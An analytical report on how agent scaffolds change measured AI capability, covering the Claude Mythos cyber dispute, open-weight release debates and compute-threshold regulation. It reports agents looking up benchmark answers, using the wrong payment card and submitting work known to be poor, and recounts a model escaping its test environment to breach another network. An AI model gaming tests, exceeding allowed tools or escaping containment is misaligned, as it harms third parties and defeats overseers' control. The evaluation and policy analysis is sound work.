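*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) found a smaller effect in newer models. Some of the tests used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover. Instructing the agent to stop and report difficulties, then having the scaffold prompt it to continue, raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points, including with GPT-5.6-sol. A specialized scaffold still did better. Adding a script that restarted lost games closed between a third and three-fifths of the remaining gap,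 although the agent already had instructions on when to restart. The improved agents also used more computation, which may explain part of the gain.

A richer scaffold can also make a weak model perform worse. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 in a scaffold designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands, a popular scaffold with more complicated tool formats.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, the ICML 2026 paper *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best scaffold raised scores about as much as choosing the best model. But good scaffolds did not close the gap between strong and weak models. With scaffolds that *Meta-Harness* had optimized automatically, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.4 percent of the tasks, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 37.6 percent, the best score reported for that model.

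Public leaderboards give similar figures but weaker evidence, since different teams build the agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The median range in scores was 15.6 points for one model in different scaffolds and 12 points for different models in one scaffold. But when teams resubmitted the same model and scaffold later, the scores differed by a median of 5.4 points.

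Scaffolds with similar accuracy can also differ in cost. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across scaffolds, but the number of tokens (pieces of text the model processes) per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold may therefore greatly change who can afford to run an agent, and how often, even if it adds nothing to what the agent can do.

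These interactions limit what a benchmark can say about a model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings on 22 benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored at least 0.94. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

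```
V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n)
```

where V_model is the variance between models, V_interaction is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a test with one scaffold can never exceed 0.5, however many tasks it includes. With four scaffolds the limit is 0.8. For judging danger, even a reliable average is not enough, because an attacker needs only one scaffold that works.

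### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested a dangerous ability, attacking the core of an operating system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31 of 70 tasks in Claude Code and 20 in another scaffold, OpenCode.

A much more public dispute began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple scaffold. They ran Claude Code in an isolated copy of a software project and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate agents then examined the most promising files and could run the program to test their ideas.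 A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Anthropic's best evidence that the model mattered is a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The company says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this task, and attributes the increase to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

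AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argued that the system around the model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder Stanislav Fort reports giving eight smaller or cheaper models a single function from the FreeBSD operating system. The function contained one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. All eight found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one recovered the full explanation of a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

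After readers asked how the models would judge the repaired FreeBSD function, AISLE tested this too, running most models three times. Only one model correctly called the code safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time.

A model that reports a flaw in everything will find every real flaw. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, one of them dangerous. If a model catches the dangerous one but also flags half of the others, its users will have about 5,000 false reports to check. The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary functions than on repaired code, which closely resembles flawed code, but AISLE's test does not measure it.

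AISLE's experiment therefore shows that small models can recognize some serious flaws once pointed to the right code. It doesn't show that they can search a whole project, reject false leads or build a working attack. Fort acknowledges that the prompts contained hints and that the models had no tools, and calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. In this test, people who already knew where the flaws were narrowed the search, though a good scaffold could plausibly do that instead.

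In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models a plain prompt and a whole file, eight times each. None gave a completely correct account of either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. They did better when given only the relevant function. Eight plain prompts are a much weaker search than Anthropic's, which found the OpenBSD flaw over about a thousand runs.

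Vidoc Security, another company in the business, used a richer scaffold in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. A model first divided a file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the project. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw and another in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three of their runs. Both got only partial results on two other programs.

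Taken together, the Semgrep and Vidoc results on OpenBSD make a rough two-by-two test:

| | Plain prompt, whole file (Semgrep) | Chunked workflow (Vidoc) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

The scaffold seems to have determined the result for one model but had no effect on the other's. This is only suggestive, because the companies used different prompts and grading, and the samples are tiny. Vidoc's workflow also began with a file known to contain the flaw, and its results don't include a count of false alarms from the other chunks.

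Later tests add to the evidence that models differ in more than overall strength. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, November 2026) reports a study by the security company Echo, which ran three models in the same scaffold on the same open-source code. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential flaws remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, and just one was found by all three. Some of this difference may be chance, since two runs of the same model can also find different flaws. An attacker who uses several models may find more flaws than an attacker who uses only the best one.

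Anthropic benefits if people believe its model is exceptional, while AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc benefit if customers believe that the model is not enough. Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's view. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could build working exploits by itself and take over small, poorly defended simulated company networks. None of the three replications tried to produce a working attack. They make a good case that scaffolds can draw much of the ability to find flaws out of models that were already public, but they do not refute Anthropic's Firefox result.

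### Tests of what agents tend to do

The tests so far measure ability. Disposition is harder to measure, because an agent that never does something harmful may be unable or unwilling to do it, or may not have been in a situation that calls for it.

An easy way to test a model is to describe a situation to it without a scaffold and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) objects that this assumes the model will behave the same way inside an agent, where its input is a long, complicated stream of material from its environment rather than one short question. The paper treats how often the assumption fails as an open question.

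According to Starace, Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six leading models in four configurations, with 62,808 observations, and found that changing the scaffold had only small effects on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. This is evidence against the idea that putting a safe model in a scaffold usually makes it unsafe. But a small average effect on safety benchmarks could hide large effects in a few situations, and those situations may be the dangerous ones.

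Studies suggest that some of agents' working habits depend on the scaffold and others do not. Vats and Golev found that each of their three scaffolds had its own typical failures, such as idle loops in one, and that these were the same for both models. METR noticed that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which prompts the model to keep a to-do list, sometimes kept following a plan that had turned out badly. In one run, it discovered at the last of four steps that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist. These are a few observations and do not measure how often the behaviors occur.

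Other habits were much harder to change. Ríos-García and colleagues found that their scientific agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68 percent of the records they examined. The pattern persisted even when they gave the agents most of a successful run to continue from. They conclude that better scaffolds cannot fix the problem and that developers need to train models to reason differently. However, the reasoning had a similar structure in all three models, so switching to another current model would not have fixed the problem either.

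A scaffold can still determine whether a model's harmful tendency does any damage. When Kapoor and colleagues inspected their logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and others that had used the wrong credit card to book flights. Removing the web search and the payment tool would have prevented both, but the model would still tend to do the same thing in another scaffold that provided those tools.

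## Open weights and where to regulate

A company that runs its own model can take away an agent's payment tool. Once it publishes the weights, whoever downloads them chooses the tools, the scaffold and any further training. Before publishing, the company therefore has to judge what the model could do in scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

### The argument against release

The argument against publishing a capable model's weights has three premises. A developer cannot recall weights after people have copied them. Scaffolds and fine-tuning methods keep improving. Tests before release use only the methods available at the time, so they can understate what the model will later be able to do. A model could therefore pass its tests and become dangerous later, when its developer can no longer withdraw it.

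Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no company can enforce a guardrail on downloaded weights. It also reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weights model, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The main disagreement is about how much later methods can add.

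In 2025 several people argued about this on LessWrong. One held that safety evaluators consistently fail to elicit models' full capabilities. By this account, even an hour of learning to write better prompts brought large gains, and coding agents such as Claude Code owed their lead mainly to their scaffolds. To be sure that a model was safe, they argued, evaluators would have to be better at elicitation than engineers are today or will be in the next two, five or ten years. The participant added that evaluators who fall short create false confidence, while those who succeed help everyone build stronger agents.

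Another participant answered that scaffolds add less than that. Claude Opus 4 scored 67 percent on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74 percent in a fuller setup. METR had worked hard on scaffolds for its own tests, and they had outperformed many commercial ones, but it gained less from this work than it would have from waiting six months for AI companies to improve their post-training. The participant took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold available three years later would not have changed METR's results drastically.

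This evidence is strongest for coding, where companies had already put great effort into elicitation. One participant guessed that the scaffold for Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, took at most a tenth as many hours to build as Claude Code. Better scaffolds may still improve performance a lot on tasks like that.

The reply is also less reassuring about open weights than about closed models. The participant who doubted scaffolds worried more about a post-training overhang, and saw the arrival of reasoning models as evidence that one had existed. Customers of a closed model mostly have to wait for its developer to do more post-training, while anyone with the weights, the skill and enough computers can do it themselves. A third participant thought the overhang had probably not grown since GPT-4, but still found it plausible that people who tried hard enough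 could get much more help with biological weapons from existing models.

OpenAI tried to measure this kind of overhang before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous test must cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them while it had access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text.

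Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for both risks. Its release may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available in open models, but on most of the biological tests, some existing open model already scored about as well.

This is a much harder test than running the model as released, and few attackers in 2025 could have trained the model better than OpenAI did. The test bears directly on the third premise because it includes training that an outsider might add later. But it covers only 2025 methods and two kinds of harm, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

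### The case for release

OpenAI's comparison with other open models reflects the main argument for release, which is that a model should be judged by the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. If an attacker can download an equally good model elsewhere, withholding this one protects nobody. But this standard can miss risk that accumulates over a series of releases, because each model adds little when it is only slightly better than the last.

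The limits of scaffolds also support releasing model weights, at least for weaker models. Even good scaffolds have not closed the gap between weak and strong models, so a developer can reasonably expect some abilities to stay out of reach unless someone retrains the model.

The effect of restricting closed models depends partly on how soon an open model catches up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first publicly available closed model to reach each leading open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

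In cybersecurity the lag may be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, compared the strongest open model in that field, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones, whose questions can end up in training data. Companies also have unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best model in existence than these figures suggest.

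Defenders can also use open models, including on private code they would not send to another company. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the fall of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. A wave of critical security flaws followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for a forced, expensive change in how the whole industry works with software.

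Firefox's developers publish the source code of a security fix before users receive the version that contains it, which gives attackers an advantage in the meantime. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. One of them let an attacker copy files from a Firefox user's computer once the user visited a web page. The published fix shows where the flaw is, so the model can skip the search that made the Mythos replications hard to interpret. Lambert adds that an attacker still has to put such a page online and get people to visit it.

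Uren (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, June 2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that nobody can now confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That is probably right over a year or two. Limits on a new closed model can still help, because open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws first, if the fixes reach users.

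### Compute thresholds

A law that applies before a model's release must specify which models it covers. California and the EU both use training computation, which a company can estimate in advance and few companies can afford in large amounts. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

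On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). They included models that set new performance records. SB 53's duties for frontier models would not apply to them, however capable they are, even though the law is aimed at companies like Anthropic.

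A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the largest Claude models may be exceptions that still exceeded the threshold. The commenter supposed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and guessed that 2026 methods need about a third as much computation for the same result. A new model of equal ability would then take about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold.

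If methods kept improving threefold every year, such a model would need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations a year later. It would fall below a threshold of 10^25 roughly two years after falling below 10^26, since two threefold improvements make a factor of nine. Lowering the threshold therefore only delays the problem. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

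Measures of pretraining leave out even more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference between these models must come from later training. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

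### Rules about models and their surroundings

Tests of ability avoid this problem if they are good enough. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to evaluations that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". It lists scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation at run time among the ways to do so. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, and must also match the model's "expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding.

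This is a good answer to the complaint that evaluators test a bare model. It covers planned uses and known uses of similar models, but not a scaffold that someone invents two years later. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track for the role such rules give them.

SB 53 is less specific. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk but sets no standard for elicitation. It also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion won't cover most serious cases, because a competent agent needs a competent model, so the model will have contributed materially. The exclusion might leave a large gap if scaffolds supplied most of an agent's danger.

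In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers cannot make a model safe by itself, and that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters. A model asked to write a persuasive message for a phishing email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the malicious part is the link or attachment that somebody adds later. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defense, likewise treats the model, scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy together as the unit of risk in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).

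The phishing argument applies less well to an agent that picks the victim, writes the email and attaches the file, because the model's context then contains most of the evidence of fraud. An attacker's scaffold can still hide the fraud by splitting the task into calls that each look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that testing a model cannot establish how safe its uses are, but testing can still show what a wide range of those uses would have in common.

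Rules can also apply to people who change a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier could use almost 10^25 more without taking on a provider's duties. Writing a scaffold involves no training, so it never meets this threshold. Regulating scaffold authors directly would be difficult because a basic scaffold is a few lines of ordinary code, and models can now write better ones themselves.

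### Rules about companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger for regulation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate a small number of companies, selected by features such as their total spending on AI research. The duties would cover how a company develops, secures and uses all its models, so they would not lapse when training became cheaper or moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

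The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, also works at this level. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The commitments are voluntary and cover only the companies that signed, but they apply regardless of how much computation was used to train a model.

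### Three test cases

Suppose there are three users of AI models. A fraudster with a scaffold copied from the internet accesses a closed model through its developer's API, the interface that outside programs use to call it. A criminal group runs an open-weights model on its own machines in a secret scaffold. An AI company uses an unreleased model for its own research. The table shows who could be held to each kind of rule and what the rule would miss.

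| Rule applies to | Closed model, public scaffold | Open weights, private scaffold | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer; misses strong models below the threshold | Original developer; misses cheap later training | Developer; misses strong models below the threshold |
| Model evaluation | Developer, who can retest; misses untried scaffolds | Original developer, before release; misses later scaffolds and fine-tuning | Developer; misses everything if testing starts only at launch |
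| Downstream modifiers | Customers who fine-tune; misses the fraudster, who changes only prompts | The group, if identified; misses small modifications | Nobody downstream |
| Scaffold authors | Maintainers of the public code; misses private copies | The group, if identified; misses unknown authors | Developer's engineers; misses risks from the model itself |
| API access | Developer; misses fraud split into harmless-looking requests | Nobody; misses the whole case | Nobody outside; misses the company's own staff and agents |
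| Deployment and use | Fraudster; often acts only after the harm | The group, if caught; often acts only after the harm | Developer; misses uses that outsiders cannot see |
| Developing company | Developer; misses the fraudster's own conduct | Original developer, for its decision to release; misses the group | Developer; misses what it conceals from auditors |

The most useful place to control the fraudster's access is the API. The scaffold may run on the fraudster's own computer, but every call to the model passes through the servers of the model's developer. The developer can monitor those calls, close the account and repeat its evaluations when a better scaffold appears. A rule for the scaffold's maintainers would burden many honest programmers and do little to stop someone who already has a copy of the scaffold.

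The decision to release a model's weights is the last good opportunity to control its use. After that, a group with the weights can remove refusals, train the model further and change the scaffold without telling anyone. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI's finding that safeguards on such models are easy to bypass and that the models are much cheaper to run. If the group rents computers, a law could require the cloud company to check its customers, but this would not cover machines the group owns. The regulator may also have no authority over a release in another country. The remaining options are policing and better defenses, where Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort anyway.

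Regulation that begins at release comes too late, because an unreleased model can harm outsiders without any customer using it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of its best public model. By Booz Allen's account, a model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another organization's live network, an event now known as the Hugging Face incident. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation.

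SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send summaries to the state. But the compute threshold determines which models count as frontier models. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the market, so it is less certain that they cover models used only internally. Company-level rules fit internal use best because they can apply before a company decides to release a model.

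They need information that only the company has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee agents and what computing power is used for. It also proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all its computing work and publish the totals by purpose. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

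METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early attempt at outside scrutiny, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. The evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with legal powers could examine such evidence in confidence, and its access wouldn't depend on a contract with the company, as a voluntarily hired auditor's does.
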